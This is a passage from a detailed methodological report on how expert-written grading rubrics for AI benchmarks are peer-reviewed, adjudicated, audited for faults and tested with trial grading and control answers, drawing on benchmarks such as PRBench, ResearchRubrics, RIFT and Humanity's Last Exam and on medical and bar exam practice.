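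Most of these repairs are clear improvements, but the merged criterion covers "untrusted or unmanaged devices", and graders may disagree about an answer that mentions only one of the two. Dixit and Hosseini's results for "at least one of" criteria show how much a score can depend on how graders read such wording. Deleting criteria about presentation is a policy choice. The benchmark's builders believe that such requirements belong in the prompt, whereas PRBench has a rubric category for following instructions, which includes fitting the answer to the reader's role.

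All eight faults concern a criterion's wording or whether it is worth including, not whether it is true. The model also examines existing criteria one at a time, so it cannot flag a missing one. The builders had some reason for this focus, since they found that human authors reliably produced correct answers but needed several attempts to turn them into atomic, unambiguous criteria. To catch false or missing criteria, they relied on an independent reviewer who had written neither the prompt nor the rubric. Within the loop, the expert examines only what the model has flagged, and the reviewer then runs the same kind of check again, so a fault that the model misses the first time may well survive every pass.

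The loop also left the weights inconsistent across rubrics. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* counts every criterion equally in its main score because experts differed in severity and rubrics used different weighting schemes, which made the weights meaningful only within a single rubric. Peer review is poorly suited to correcting these differences if each reviewer sees one rubric at a time, since unusually severe weights are hard to recognize without others to compare them with.

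### Automated checks and random audits in PRBench

PRBench combines the second expert's edit with an automated check of whether the criteria follow the drafting rules, particularly those on objectivity and self-contained wording. People also review a random subset of tasks for overall quality and correctness. Because this subset includes criteria that the automated check passed, the review can reveal faults the check missed as well as its false alarms. Reviewing only flagged criteria would reveal just the false alarms. The review fixes only the sampled tasks unless the builders use what they find to correct the rest. Akyürek and colleagues don't report the size of the sample or how many faults the review found.

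Once the rubrics were complete, experts who had not written the tasks marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short written reason. Agreement meant that the criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. PRBench rubrics average 17.6 criteria, so the 93.9% agreement mentioned earlier means about one disputed criterion per rubric. Some objections will be mistaken, and the adjudicator must decide which.

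The result is encouraging about the criteria PRBench contains, but it doesn't cover missing criteria, because the experts voted only on existing ones. A yes-or-no vote may also miss faults that an expert considers minor but that affect the score. PRBench's published sample rubrics still have the bundled and overlapping criteria described earlier, despite a second expert's review and software meant to enforce the rules.

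### Independent and collaborative review

A reviewer can fix more problems by talking to the author than by working alone. Suppose an outside reviewer finds a criterion in a tax rubric that seems irrelevant. Working alone, the reviewer can only delete it or keep it. If the two talk, the author may explain that a client once lost money on this point, and they can rewrite the criterion to make its purpose clear or add the missing fact to the prompt.

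The disadvantage is that the two experts may settle on wording that makes sense only to them. Even a single word can be interpreted differently. Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu (2019), in *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments*, cite a survey of 70 British examiners who helped write or approve medical exam questions. For 51 of them, "always" meant 100% of the time, but three took it to mean 80%.

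Reviewers can share assumptions with task writers before the two discuss a task. GDPval's reviewers came mainly from the same pool as its task writers. OpenAI's researchers read all the early tasks, picked the experts whose tasks were consistently good, and trained them as reviewers. The best of these became lead reviewers, who found and promoted others. This is a sensible way to find people who understand the job, and it probably makes the tasks more uniform, but it also selects people whose idea of a good task resembles the researchers' own. Each round of promotion repeats that selection. The research team regularly checked approved tasks, but those checks might not correct for this because the same team made the first selection.

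*Office Comprehension Benchmark* went furthest in the other direction. For some prompts in supply chain management, manufacturing and accounting, the experts who wrote the rubric came from a different organisation than those who wrote the question and reference answer. This was meant to reduce anchoring on the original author's view of the problem. It is hard to judge from the scores whether these rubrics are better. AI systems did worst in three fields that included supply chain and accounting, perhaps because the independent experts required points that other rubrics would have missed. But the fields may simply be harder, or the outside experts may have asked for things that the prompt didn't call for.

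Independent reviewers also raise objections that their colleagues would not share. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult questions with fixed answers, had several experts review a sample of its biology, chemistry and health questions, and they disputed about 18% of the sample. The figure would have been 25% if one expert's objection had been enough to flag a question. Some of the additional objections may come from the reviewer who knew the topic best, and others from a misreading. A pipeline with only one reviewer can't distinguish between the two, so it is safer to treat an objection as a reason to check the item again than as a final decision.

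The order of the steps can preserve some of the advantages of both approaches. In GPQA, the first expert answered alone, then saw the explanation and helped to improve the question, and a different expert independently tested the revised version. A rubric reviewer could similarly note the main points of a good answer before opening the draft rubric. Those notes would take far less time than a full answer and would still show what the author had left out.

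Reviewers can also be given tasks that they can't complete by skimming. For its simpler questions about the contents of a file, *Office Comprehension Benchmark* had two annotators separately verify each answer and mark the exact passage, table cell or part of an image that supported it. Items were discarded if the annotators could not reliably find the evidence. Reviewers of a legal rubric could similarly be asked to look up the provision behind each criterion. Reviewers can also try grading real answers with the rubric, which shows how each criterion works in use.

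### Exams before and after peer review

No benchmark discussed here has isolated the effect of the second expert. The figures from PRBench and GDPval describe the finished product, which reflects the combined work of authors, reviewers and automated checks. *Humanity's Last Exam* comes closer to testing review, because it removed or revised suspect questions and then audited a new sample of 200. Its final estimate was that experts disputed 15.4% of the public questions. But removing a bad question and improving it have the same effect on this rate, so the rate doesn't show how well review repairs flawed items.

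Medical and pharmacy schools have studied peer review of multiple-choice questions for longer. Karthikeyan and colleagues searched for research on what helps or hinders the writing of good exam questions in medical schools. Of the 1,997 articles they found, 13 met their criteria, and three of these compared exam questions from before and after schools introduced review by colleagues or a committee. All three reported improvements, but none had a control group.

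*Peer review improves the quality of MCQ examinations* (Malau-Aduli and Zimitat, 2012) compared exams from the first three years of an Australian medical course. The 2008 exams were set before peer review was introduced and the 2009 and 2010 exams afterward, all following the same topic plan. The later exams were more reliable and had fewer questions with negative discrimination, meaning that strong students got them wrong more often than weak ones. Negative discrimination often indicates a wrong answer key or misleading wording. However, the school had introduced other quality checks along with peer review, so the improvement can't be credited to the reviewers alone.

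A Saudi study of two consecutive years, also covered by Karthikeyan and colleagues, found that discrimination improved in medicine, paediatrics and surgery after a review committee began work, but difficulty improved significantly only in medicine. At an American school, staff of the national examining board rated questions from three exams without knowing which year each came from, which removed one source of bias, the rater's wish to see progress. They gave higher ratings to questions from the two exams written after the school had set up a review committee. The school had also adopted guidelines for writing questions, so here too the committee was only part of the change.

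The most detailed figures come from a pharmacy programme. In *Overcoming pitfalls*, Wilby, El Hajj and colleagues (2018) studied a rule requiring two colleagues to review every exam using a guidance document. They compared 21 reviews of midterm exams (637 questions) with 21 reviews of final exams (1,003 questions). The exam writers received feedback after the midterms.

| Share of questions flagged | Midterms | Finals | p-value |
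|---|---|---|---|
| Poor practice in question design | 15.8% | 6.45% | 0.014 |
| Language and grammar | 9.68% | 10.0% | 0.305 |

These percentages count the faults that reviewers found in newly submitted questions, not in corrected drafts, so the fall in design faults suggests that authors learned from the feedback. But midterms and finals may also differ in other ways, and Wilby and colleagues had no group of authors who received no feedback. Language errors were as common as before, so reviewers still had to catch them. Few questions had accuracy problems at either stage, which fits Microsoft's experience that experts usually know the right answer and have more trouble with the form of the question.

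Some of this probably carries over to rubrics. Bundled criteria and vague wording are faults of form, and an author who has had several criteria returned for splitting will presumably start to write atomic ones. The exam studies are less informative about coverage, because a multiple-choice question can be sound by itself, while a rubric made up entirely of sound criteria can still omit what matters most.

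A stronger experiment would need a comparison group. Ali and Ruit (2015), in *The Impact of item flaws, testing at low cognitive level*, used one to study repairs to exam questions that had performed badly in an earlier exam. They removed flaws from 21 questions and made them more demanding, replaced or deleted useless answer options in another 11, and left 23 unchanged. The unchanged questions matter because questions chosen for one bad result tend to do better the next time even if nobody edits them. Benchmark builders could adapt the design by sending a random half of their draft rubrics to a second expert. Outside experts could then list the wrong, unclear and missing criteria in every rubric, without knowing which ones the second expert had reviewed.

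## Final adjudication by a separate reviewer

The author and the reviewer may still disagree about a criterion after peer review, so a separate adjudicator makes the final decisions about the rubric and the task. These cover whether the task enters the benchmark, the content of the prompt, which criteria stay, and how much weight each one gets.

An author can dispute a peer reviewer's objection, and an adjudicator has the authority to end that dispute. Without an adjudicator, the dispute can continue until time runs out. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, one language model revises the criteria and a model from another family audits them. The two exchange arguments until the auditor accepts the rubric or the exchange reaches a preset limit. The longest debate that the builders inspected ran to 28 messages after the opening audit. No third party settles a debate that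 reaches the limit.

An adjudicator can reread the whole rubric or rule only on open disputes. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which describes how to assess AI agents that do physics research, uses the narrower approach for grading. One person assesses the work and another reviews the assessment. An adjudicator steps in only if a remaining disagreement could affect the verdict on a criterion, the fairness or validity of the test, or the decision to run it again. The adjudicator receives the task, the full rubric, the relevant evidence, both sets of decisions and the precise question in dispute. This saves expert time, but a mistake that both the assessor and the reviewer missed never reaches the adjudicator.

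### One editor, a panel or the organisers

In ResearchRubrics, Expert 3 adjudicates alone. A single editor can keep the prompt and the rubric consistent with each other, but nobody can object if that editor makes a mistake.

*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has a panel of three experts decide which criteria to keep. The benchmark tests whether an AI doctor asks patients the right questions, using 5,200 invented patient cases and more than 60,000 criteria. Language models propose the criteria, score their own proposals, and revise those that fall below a threshold. The three experts then review each surviving criterion in parallel. Each votes to keep or delete it and can suggest changes, such as clearer wording or a narrower scope. A criterion needs two "keep" votes to stay. Finally, the system merges overlapping criteria and revises the wording in line with the experts'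 comments.

The experts vote independently, so they can't rely on each other's opinions. However, they all start from the same list of model-written candidates, and the ballot doesn't let them add missing questions. Their votes decide which criteria are kept, but the system merges the criteria afterwards, so the experts approve an earlier wording than the one the benchmark uses.

The organisers of a benchmark can also act as adjudicators. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for a financial research benchmark with more than 50 contributors from over 40 organisations. For each report-writing task, financial experts draft a 100-point rubric, usually with 12 to 16 items. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refines its structure and clarifies the scoring, at least three other experts review it, and the organisers consolidate the final version. The organisers also chose 40 report-writing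 tasks from 218 candidates, after at least three experts had scored and commented on each. For questions with a fixed answer, the organisers make the final decision after considering the reviewers' answers, comments and ratings, along with evaluations by language models.

Organisers see every rubric, so they can notice when one author is much stricter than the others. But they may know less about a subject such as reinsurance than the reviewer they overrule, and Li and colleagues give no rule for cases where reviewers' advice conflicts. Organisers also have an interest in the result, since a benchmark attracts more attention when current systems score poorly on it. This is a reason to have someone outside the project check the rubrics the organisers changed most.

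Some benchmarks adjudicate only a sample of tasks. In *Xpertbench*, senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks to see whether the rubric is consistent, fits the task and can be graded. For the other 70%, the peer reviewer's decision is in effect final. PRBench ends with a vote by an independent expert, but Akyürek and colleagues use it to assess the finished rubrics, not to settle their text.

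Adjudication has to be the last step, whoever has the authority to decide. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, 71 experts examined 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria. A separate review pass followed. The final benchmark kept 406 tasks, of which 394 have feedback from a human expert and 12 have only a model's review. The builders later adapted tasks and rubrics and selected among the criteria, and they state that this was not a new round of human review. AI systems may therefore be tested on some text that differs from what the experts read.

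### How much a third reader catches

A final adjudicator can catch flaws that peer review misses. In a hypothetical draft of 100 criteria, suppose 20 are flawed. A peer reviewer who catches 60% of the flaws leaves 8, and an adjudicator who catches half of those leaves 4.

The second rate is probably too optimistic, because a competent reader has already overlooked the remaining flaws. If the adjudicator has the same training and habits as the reviewer, the same flaws will look right to both. If the adjudicator catches only 20% of them, 6.4 flaws remain.

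| What the adjudicator does | Flawed criteria left |
|---|---|
| No adjudication | 8 |
| Reads everything, catches half of what remains | 4 |
| Reads everything, catches 20% of what remains | 6.4 |
| Reads 30% of the tasks, catches half of what remains there | 6.8 |
| Reads only criteria that the author and reviewer dispute | 8 |

The last row assumes that nobody objected to the eight flaws the reviewer missed. An adjudicator who rules only on disputes can still protect a sound criterion from a mistaken objection, but the table doesn't count this benefit. It also leaves out mistakes the adjudicator introduces. After peer review, 92 of the 100 criteria are sound. If the adjudicator with the 20% catch rate spoils two of them while editing, 8.4 flawed criteria remain, up from eight before the final stage.

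The choice of adjudicator may matter more than the number of readers, because someone from another firm, court system or school of thought is more likely to notice assumptions the author and reviewer share.

Suppose a panel of three experts votes on each criterion, each expert is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

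The number of "keep" votes required also matters. Applied to a list of 80 sound and 20 flawed criteria, the same three experts would produce these results on average:

| "Keep" votes required | Sound criteria kept (of 80) | Flawed criteria kept (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 79.4 | 9.8 |
| Two, as in MedDialogRubrics | 71.7 | 2.1 |
| Three | 41.0 | 0.2 |

Requiring two votes to keep a criterion removes most of the flawed criteria, but also about eight sound ones. In a rubric for medical interviews, each of those eight could be a question that the AI doctor can now omit without losing points. Requiring all three votes would discard nearly half of the sound criteria. A panel that can only keep or delete criteria is better at removing errors than at ensuring coverage, so someone still has to look for missing criteria afterwards.

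Shared blind spots weaken panels too. Suppose that all three experts misjudge the same 15 of every 100 criteria, and each independently misjudges five more. Each expert is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only about 84%. If the experts made all the same mistakes, the panel would be no more accurate than one expert.

### Disputed criteria and disputed grades

"Adjudication" can also mean settling how a finished rubric applies to an answer. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this to obtain reference grades for a benchmark of deep research agents. Ten PhD-level annotators worked on 12 reports, which gave 3,695 report-criterion pairs. Two annotators labelled each pair as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing each other's labels or those of the LLM judges. Where they disagreed, a third annotator reread the relevant passages and decided.

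The first two labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.841. Huang and colleagues correctly computed this before the third annotator stepped in, because adjudication leaves only one label per pair and removes the disagreement that kappa measures. They don't give the number of disputes, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from kappa. Annotators who use three labels in similar proportions agree by chance at least one third of the time, so the first two labels differed on at most about (1 − 0.841) × 2/3 = 10.6% of the pairs, or some 390.

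The high kappa isn't evidence that the criteria are right. A language model wrote them from links between Wikipedia articles, and the third annotator decided only whether a report contained the required knowledge. One criterion for a report on the history of dungeon-exploration games is whether it covers the use of predefined seeds to generate large worlds. Huang and colleagues call this an "optional technical extension". Two annotators can easily agree that a report doesn't mention seeds, or a third can settle their disagreement, without anyone asking whether a good report needs to mention them.

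The two kinds of dispute can look alike at first. Suppose one criterion in the finance director's rubric requires advice to contact the bank before 31 December, and an answer recommends speaking to the lenders "soon". If two graders disagree about this answer, a third can decide. But if many answers use similar wording, the dispute is about the criterion, and settling it one answer at a time would hide that.

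*APTER* (2026), which uses rubrics to train language models, has experts diagnose their disagreements with the judge model as a separate step. The expert first determines whether the answer is actually bad, the judge misapplied the criterion, the criterion for that question is flawed, or the general list from which the criteria derive is flawed. If the judge misapplied the criterion, the judge needs correcting, while a flawed criterion needs new wording or a new weight. Without this step, a team could waste time training a judge to follow a bad criterion.

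It also matters who settles the grades. In a validation study for *DoGBench*, a scoring model matched the human reference on 310 of 330 criteria. One of the paper's authors resolved disagreements in that reference after the review, and the paper warns that the figure does not measure blinded agreement between two people. An adjudicator who had no part in the project and couldn't see the model's verdicts would make the reference more independent.

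### Third raters in exams

Exam boards used third raters long before AI benchmarks existed. Hill (2001) defines adjudication as the systematic rereading of an essay when two raters disagree on its score, and shows that a board must first decide what counts as disagreement. In Pennsylvania, raters scored each essay in five domains. One possible rule was to reread every essay on which they differed in any domain, and another was to reread only essays whose totals differed by three points or more. If one rater gave 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 and the other gave 3 in every domain, both totals would be 15, and only the first rule would send the essay to a third reader. Hill expects tighter rules to make scoring more accurate, but they also require more rereading. Rubric scores raise the same problem, since two graders can reach the same total by crediting different criteria.

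The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops the new US bar exam, describes an elaborate version of this procedure in *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Two trained graders independently score each written answer, and the software hides each score from the other grader to reduce anchoring. If the scores are close enough, a fixed rule combines them. If not, the graders may discuss the answer, or it may go to a team leader or a senior scoring authority. Light, Reshetar and Shoemaker (2024) explain that each jurisdiction can choose between discussion and a decision by a grading leader. Discussion may reveal that one grader overlooked a paragraph, but it may also favour the more confident grader.

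When a third rater gives a score, the board needs a rule for combining it with the others. Suppose the original scores are 2 and 6, the third rater gives 5, and the pass mark is 5.

| Rule | Calculation | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two original scores | (2 + 6) ÷ 2 | 4.0 |
| Mean of all three scores, known as parity | (2 + 6 + 5) ÷ 3 | 4.3 |
| Mean of the third score and the closer original, known as tertium quid | (6 + 5) ÷ 2 | 5.5 |
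| Third score replaces both | 5 | 5.0 |

The candidate fails if the score of 2 counts and passes if it doesn't. Averaging all the scores makes sense if the raters differ by chance around a fair mark. Dropping the outlier is better if one rater misread the answer. Replacement uses only the third rater's score. In an early presentation, NCBE (2024) announced this rule for the new bar exam, with a lead grader giving the final score whenever the two graders differed.

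All of these procedures start only when graders disagree. If both graders overlook the same error, their scores match and no third rater sees the answer. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* raises a further problem of fairness when boards double-score only some answers. Candidates whose answers get a second reading may have a mistake corrected, while others have no such chance. Adjudicating only a sample of a benchmark's rubrics is less unfair, since every AI system faces the same tasks, but the uncorrected mistakes still count towards every system's score.

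Exam rules transfer only partly to rubric drafting. If the author gives a criterion a weight of +6 and the reviewer gives it +10, the adjudicator can settle on +8, but two different pieces of legal advice have no such midpoint. The bar exam's record-keeping would be easier to copy. Its software stores both original scores, the final score and who made the decision. A benchmark could similarly keep the author's and reviewer's versions of each disputed criterion, so that later users can see where the experts disagreed.

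### When both experts are right

The calculations above assume that each criterion is either sound or flawed, but professionals sometimes disagree when neither side has made a mistake. If adjudication leaves only one view in the published rubric, an AI system that follows the other loses points for advice that a competent professional might give.

If two thirds of a profession would keep a criterion and one third would delete it, both for good reasons, a panel of three experts drawn at random would vote to delete it with probability 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or about 26%. Whether the benchmark keeps the criterion would then depend on who was on the panel. A two-to-one vote can result from one expert's mistake or from a division within the profession, so the experts' written reasons are more informative than the count.

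In German exams that control entry to a profession, examiners may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong. This rule rests on two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court. As Nagl explains, such a solution may still earn fewer points if it is weakly argued. Courts fully review whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer wrong, but they leave examiners much more discretion in judging how persuasive or well structured it is.

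If a rubric treats a defensible answer as an error, the score measures agreement with the adjudicator as well as competence. LLM judges are unlikely to correct this. Nagl reports that where the rules for the Thai bar exam gave no guidance, 22 of 26 judge models scored in line with or close to the majority reading of three examiners. None reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. Adjudicators who want a minority view to earn credit therefore have to write it into the rubric.

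When a disagreement affects only the result or the reasons for it, adjudicators can write criteria that credit the argument rather than the conclusion. The finance director's rubric gives 10 points for stating that the company will breach its loan covenant. An adjudicator could instead require a conclusion that follows from the definition of EBITDA used in the answer. An answer that uses the plain forecast and predicts a breach would meet this criterion, and so would one that explains why the loan agreement allows enough one-off costs to be added back to avoid a breach. But the judge then has to follow a chain of reasoning, which is harder than looking for a statement.

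Other disagreements change which questions arise, and then the rubric needs separate paths. In Nagl's example, question A, worth four points, decides whether step B, worth six, arises, much as a contract must exist before anyone can break it. A candidate who defensibly concludes that there is no contract has no reason to discuss a breach. If the total stays at ten, this candidate can earn at most 40%. If the examiner divides by four instead, the candidate can earn full marks for much less work. The alternative path therefore needs its own steps, such as whether the buyer can recover money paid without a contract. Nagl recommends weighting the paths so that equal performance earns equal marks, even if the paths differ in length.

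The rubric must also distinguish a defensible path from a mistaken one. If the candidate wrongly denies the contract, German law forbids the examiner to penalise the same mistake again in the steps that follow from it. The examiner judges those steps against the candidate's earlier decision, but still counts any new error. If an answer contradicts itself, the grader must not choose a path just because it earns the most points. The grader must also record why a step is missing, because the omission may be correct, a consequence of an earlier mistake, or a new mistake.

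Alternative paths are difficult to fit into the usual rubric score. Many LLM judges receive one criterion at a time, so each criterion on an alternative path would have to state when it applies. The score is divided by the sum of all positive weights, so each path would need a different denominator. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on alternative paths or follow-on errors.

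A simpler safeguard is to ask about alternatives before the rubric is final. The reviewers for *OfficeTown* check for valid alternative solutions separately from correctness and completeness. In the New Hampshire wiretapping case, a reviewer who does this might argue that suppression of the evidence is a valid fallback, although the sample rubric penalises it. The adjudicator could then delete the penalty and still give the most points to the free-speech defence. No list will cover every sound answer, and Nagl would send unforeseen solutions to the examiner. Benchmark builders could similarly have the judge flag answers that give reasons for an unexpected conclusion, and ask an expert to read them before the scores are published.

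## Faults that survive review, and how they are corrected

Rubrics that several experts have approved still contain faults. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted rubric faults into kinds by having three experts annotate each of 85 rubrics from five collections. Language models wrote the rubrics in three of the collections. Experts wrote those in the other two, including ResearchRubrics, where every rubric had already passed through an author, a reviewer and an adjudicator.

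The group, from the data company Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked through the rubrics in four batches. The experts wrote free-form criticism of the first batch, and GPT-5.2 used it to propose a list of faults. The experts then labelled the rubrics using the list and noted problems it didn't cover. They revised the list after each batch and stopped when they found no new kinds of fault.

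### Eight kinds of fault

| Group | Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (graders will differ) | Subjective | A word of judgment has nothing to pin it down | 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| | Non-atomic | One score covers several requirements | 10 points if a summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| | Ungrounded | The grader lacks the facts or limits needed for the check | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, without the totals |
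| Content validity (the rubric measures the wrong thing) | Misaligned or rigid | The rubric grades another task, or demands more than the prompt reasonably implies | A haiku about winter needs five academic citations |
| | Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | The prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Consequential validity (the score is of little use) | Hackable | Padding can earn top marks | A recommendation needs ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
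| | Low signal | Good and poor answers score about the same | A database query earns points for being helpful and having a suitable tone |
| | Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | "Clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |

Some of these faults break the drafting rules, but the list also distinguishes problems that look alike. The criterion "Totals are correct" is clear, so rewording it won't help a grader who doesn't have the totals. One oversight can also cause two faults. In the finance director's rubric, the author's unstated assumption about EBITDA made the criterion on the breach too rigid and left the loan agreement's definition uncovered.

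### How common the faults are

| Fault | Kappa | Expert-written rubrics | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.59 | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | 0.54 | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | 0.73 | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.57 | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | 0.74 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Low signal | 0.86 | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | 0.70 | 26.3% | 23.3% |

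Experts' rubrics were more often rigid, while models' rubrics were more often vague or bundled. Qi and colleagues don't state how many rubrics these percentages describe. The smallest sample sizes that would give all of these percentages are 19 expert-written rubrics and 30 generated ones, so 63.2% would be 12 of 19 and 20.0% would be 6 of 30. These total 49, close to the 50 rubrics the researchers annotated separately to test automatic detectors.

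With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of rigid rubrics is about 41 to 81% for experts and 10 to 37% for models. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The smaller differences mean little. For example, one more ungrounded rubric among the experts' 19 would raise their share to 47.4%, above the models' share.

The two columns differ in more than authorship. The expert-written rubrics came from deep research tasks and complex instructions, while the generated ones came from other collections with other prompts. Longer rubrics are also more likely to be counted as "rigid", because a single rigid criterion is enough, and rubrics in ResearchRubrics average 26 criteria.

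The mean kappa reported for the three annotators is 0.64, although the eight values in the table average 0.68. Pairs of annotators agreed on 80.0%, 86.7% or 93.3% of rubrics, depending on the fault. Three people rating ten rubrics would produce these figures if they split on three, two or one of them, so the kappas may rest on very few cases. Agreement was lowest for "misaligned or rigid", the most common fault in the experts' rubrics. Qi and colleagues attribute this to different thresholds for strictness. One expert may consider a requirement excessive when another considers it ordinary professional care.

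Faults in a rubric are weakly associated with worse grading. In two of the generated collections, Qi and colleagues checked whether a judge using the rubric preferred the same answer as a person did. Rubrics averaged 3.66 faults when the two disagreed and 3.15 when they agreed. The correlation was 0.16, as one would expect if the judge's own mistakes and the type of fault also matter.

Automatic detection works less well than its best result suggests. GPT-5.2, given the definitions and examples, reached an F1 of 0.86 for subjective rubrics, but flagging every rubric would score about 0.85 if about 73% of the test rubrics had this fault, as the table implies. GPT-5.2 improved more on that baseline for rigid rubrics (0.75 compared with about 0.54), but it found none of the hackable ones. For ungrounded rubrics, measuring how much the scores varied across four answers from the same model worked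 better (0.72) than having GPT-5.2 read the text (0.44). The detectors' scores are all somewhat inflated because Qi and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on the same rubrics they used to test it.

### An audit of single criteria

Checking criteria one at a time gives a much lower fault rate. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a test of LLM judges, from human-validated criteria in four benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics. They call each criterion a "rubric", so their figures refer to single criteria. They first audited 300 criteria to see whether a grader could reach a reproducible yes-or-no verdict from the task and the answer alone. Most passed, and the team removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable.

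One example is a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information". If the task fixes no date or source, two careful graders can check the same report a month apart and reach different verdicts. Peng and colleagues would keep the criterion if the task specified either one. They could delete doubtful criteria because a test of judges needs only clear cases. A benchmark builder would usually do better to add a date, because if the criterion is deleted, reports no longer earn credit for recent information.

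A fault rate of 6% per criterion is compatible with the high fault rates per rubric. If faults fall at random, a rubric of 26 criteria has 1.6 faulty ones on average, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.94²⁶, or about 80%. Careless rubric writers probably produce several faults in the same rubric, which would leave more rubrics without any.

The audit tested whether people can grade a criterion, not whether it deserves points, so a criterion requiring academic citations in a haiku would pass. Gradable criteria also leave room for error, since two independent groups of annotators still gave different verdicts in 9.6% of cases after the cleaning.

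### Trial grading

Some faults become visible only when people grade with the rubric. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation*) therefore included trial grading when they built FIRE, a finance benchmark from the company Du Xiaoman and two Chinese universities. Each of its 2,000 open-ended questions has its own scale from 1 to 5. Several language models propose scoring rules, another model merges them into a draft, and finance experts correct the draft.

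The builders then sample answers that models have given to the question, and annotators score them with the draft. They look for three signs of trouble:

- an answer that no level of the scale fits
- wording that annotators read in different ways
- scores for the same answer that lie far apart

Any of these sends the rubric back for revision, and the cycle repeats until the rubric works. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many rubrics changed or how large a difference in scores they accepted.

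Builders learn little about whether the bottom of the scale works if they test it only on competent answers. When the same team collected human scores to train its grading model, most fell between 3 and 5, and the team had to add answers with other scores. A trial can reveal a rigid criterion only if one of the sampled answers takes a route the criterion's author didn't expect. And if all the annotators share the author's misconception, their scores will agree despite the error.

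*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests for a different property, whether a rubric separates good work from bad. Language models derived its rubrics from documents written by practitioners in 57 financial occupations. One check applies the rubric to pieces of work known to differ in quality, such as a practitioner's report and a deliberately degraded version. The rubric should score the report higher, show where the weaker version falls short, and give no points for superficial compliance. Experts or models can carry out this check, and models did so in the published experiments.

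To test a rubric on a pair of documents, builders need to know beforehand which one is better. In *FinProBench*, each task's rubric draws on the practitioner's own document, so Wang and colleagues call a human win under it "close to tautological". For a fairer comparison, they used rubrics based on other documents of the same type. The practitioners' work then averaged 73.7 points across 20 tasks and the best AI agent's averaged 70.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. A human document and a model's document therefore make a poor test pair, because nobody can say in advance which should score higher. It is safer to pair a document with a degraded copy, such as one with the risk analysis removed, because whoever made the copy knows what is missing.

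Wang and colleagues also revise or delete criteria when agreement between two evaluators is below a kappa of 0.75. This catches vague wording, but it favours criteria that are easy to check. If a builder deletes the criterion on the quality of an argument and keeps the one on the number of headings, agreement will rise but the rubric will be worse.

### Control answers

A builder can also test the grading with answers that each contain one known fault. Several benchmarks published in November 2026 test their scoring this way. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks in simulated environments, has a reference solution for each family of tasks that must pass and a set of negative controls that must each fail on exactly the point they target. An agent that immediately declares itself finished must not count as having completed the task.

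*FrontierVideo* (2026), a benchmark of video production, includes controls, which are faulty answers that should fail. For a logo animation, these are versions in which the logo is missing, has the wrong colours, appears at the wrong time or doesn't move. The benchmark also includes valid alternatives, which follow the brief in a different way and should pass. Valid alternatives matter most for expert-written rubrics, because Qi and colleagues often found such rubrics rigid. Faulty answers alone can't reveal that a criterion is too strict, because a grader that rejects everything would grade them all correctly.

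The finance director's rubric shows what such a test might turn up.

| Control answer | Appropriate score | Score under the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 1.00 | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00 |
| Complete, except that it never recommends contacting the bank | Clearly lower | 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73 |
| Complete, but also recommends reporting false figures | Near zero | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |
| Complete, but explains that a breach depends on how the loan agreement defines EBITDA | Near 1.00 | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |

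Every criterion works as written, yet an answer loses no more points for advice to deceive the bank than for a sound legal caveat. The caveat loses points because the first criterion is rigid. The answer that advises deception keeps too many points because a penalty of −10, the largest PRBench's scale allows, can't offset the 30 points earned by good work. Neither problem is easy to see when reading the criteria one by one. The builder would have to rewrite the first criterion and add a rule that caps the score when an answer recommends fraud.

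Control answers can also test a whole grading system. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks and requires models of known relative strength to finish in the expected order. To test this requirement, the team submitted a trivial benchmark and five broken graders, and all six failed. When the team shuffled the models' labels so that no true order existed, at most 1.4% of simulated benchmarks passed. Shahidi and colleagues call such checks necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a rubric that rewards length could produce the expected order if stronger models write longer answers.

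### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* went through staged expert review, and outsiders then audited it repeatedly. Its 2,500 questions have short fixed answers instead of rubrics, so critics can sometimes prove an error from the published literature. A wrong answer key also makes a system lose all credit for the question, rather than the part of the score it would lose to a wrong rubric criterion.

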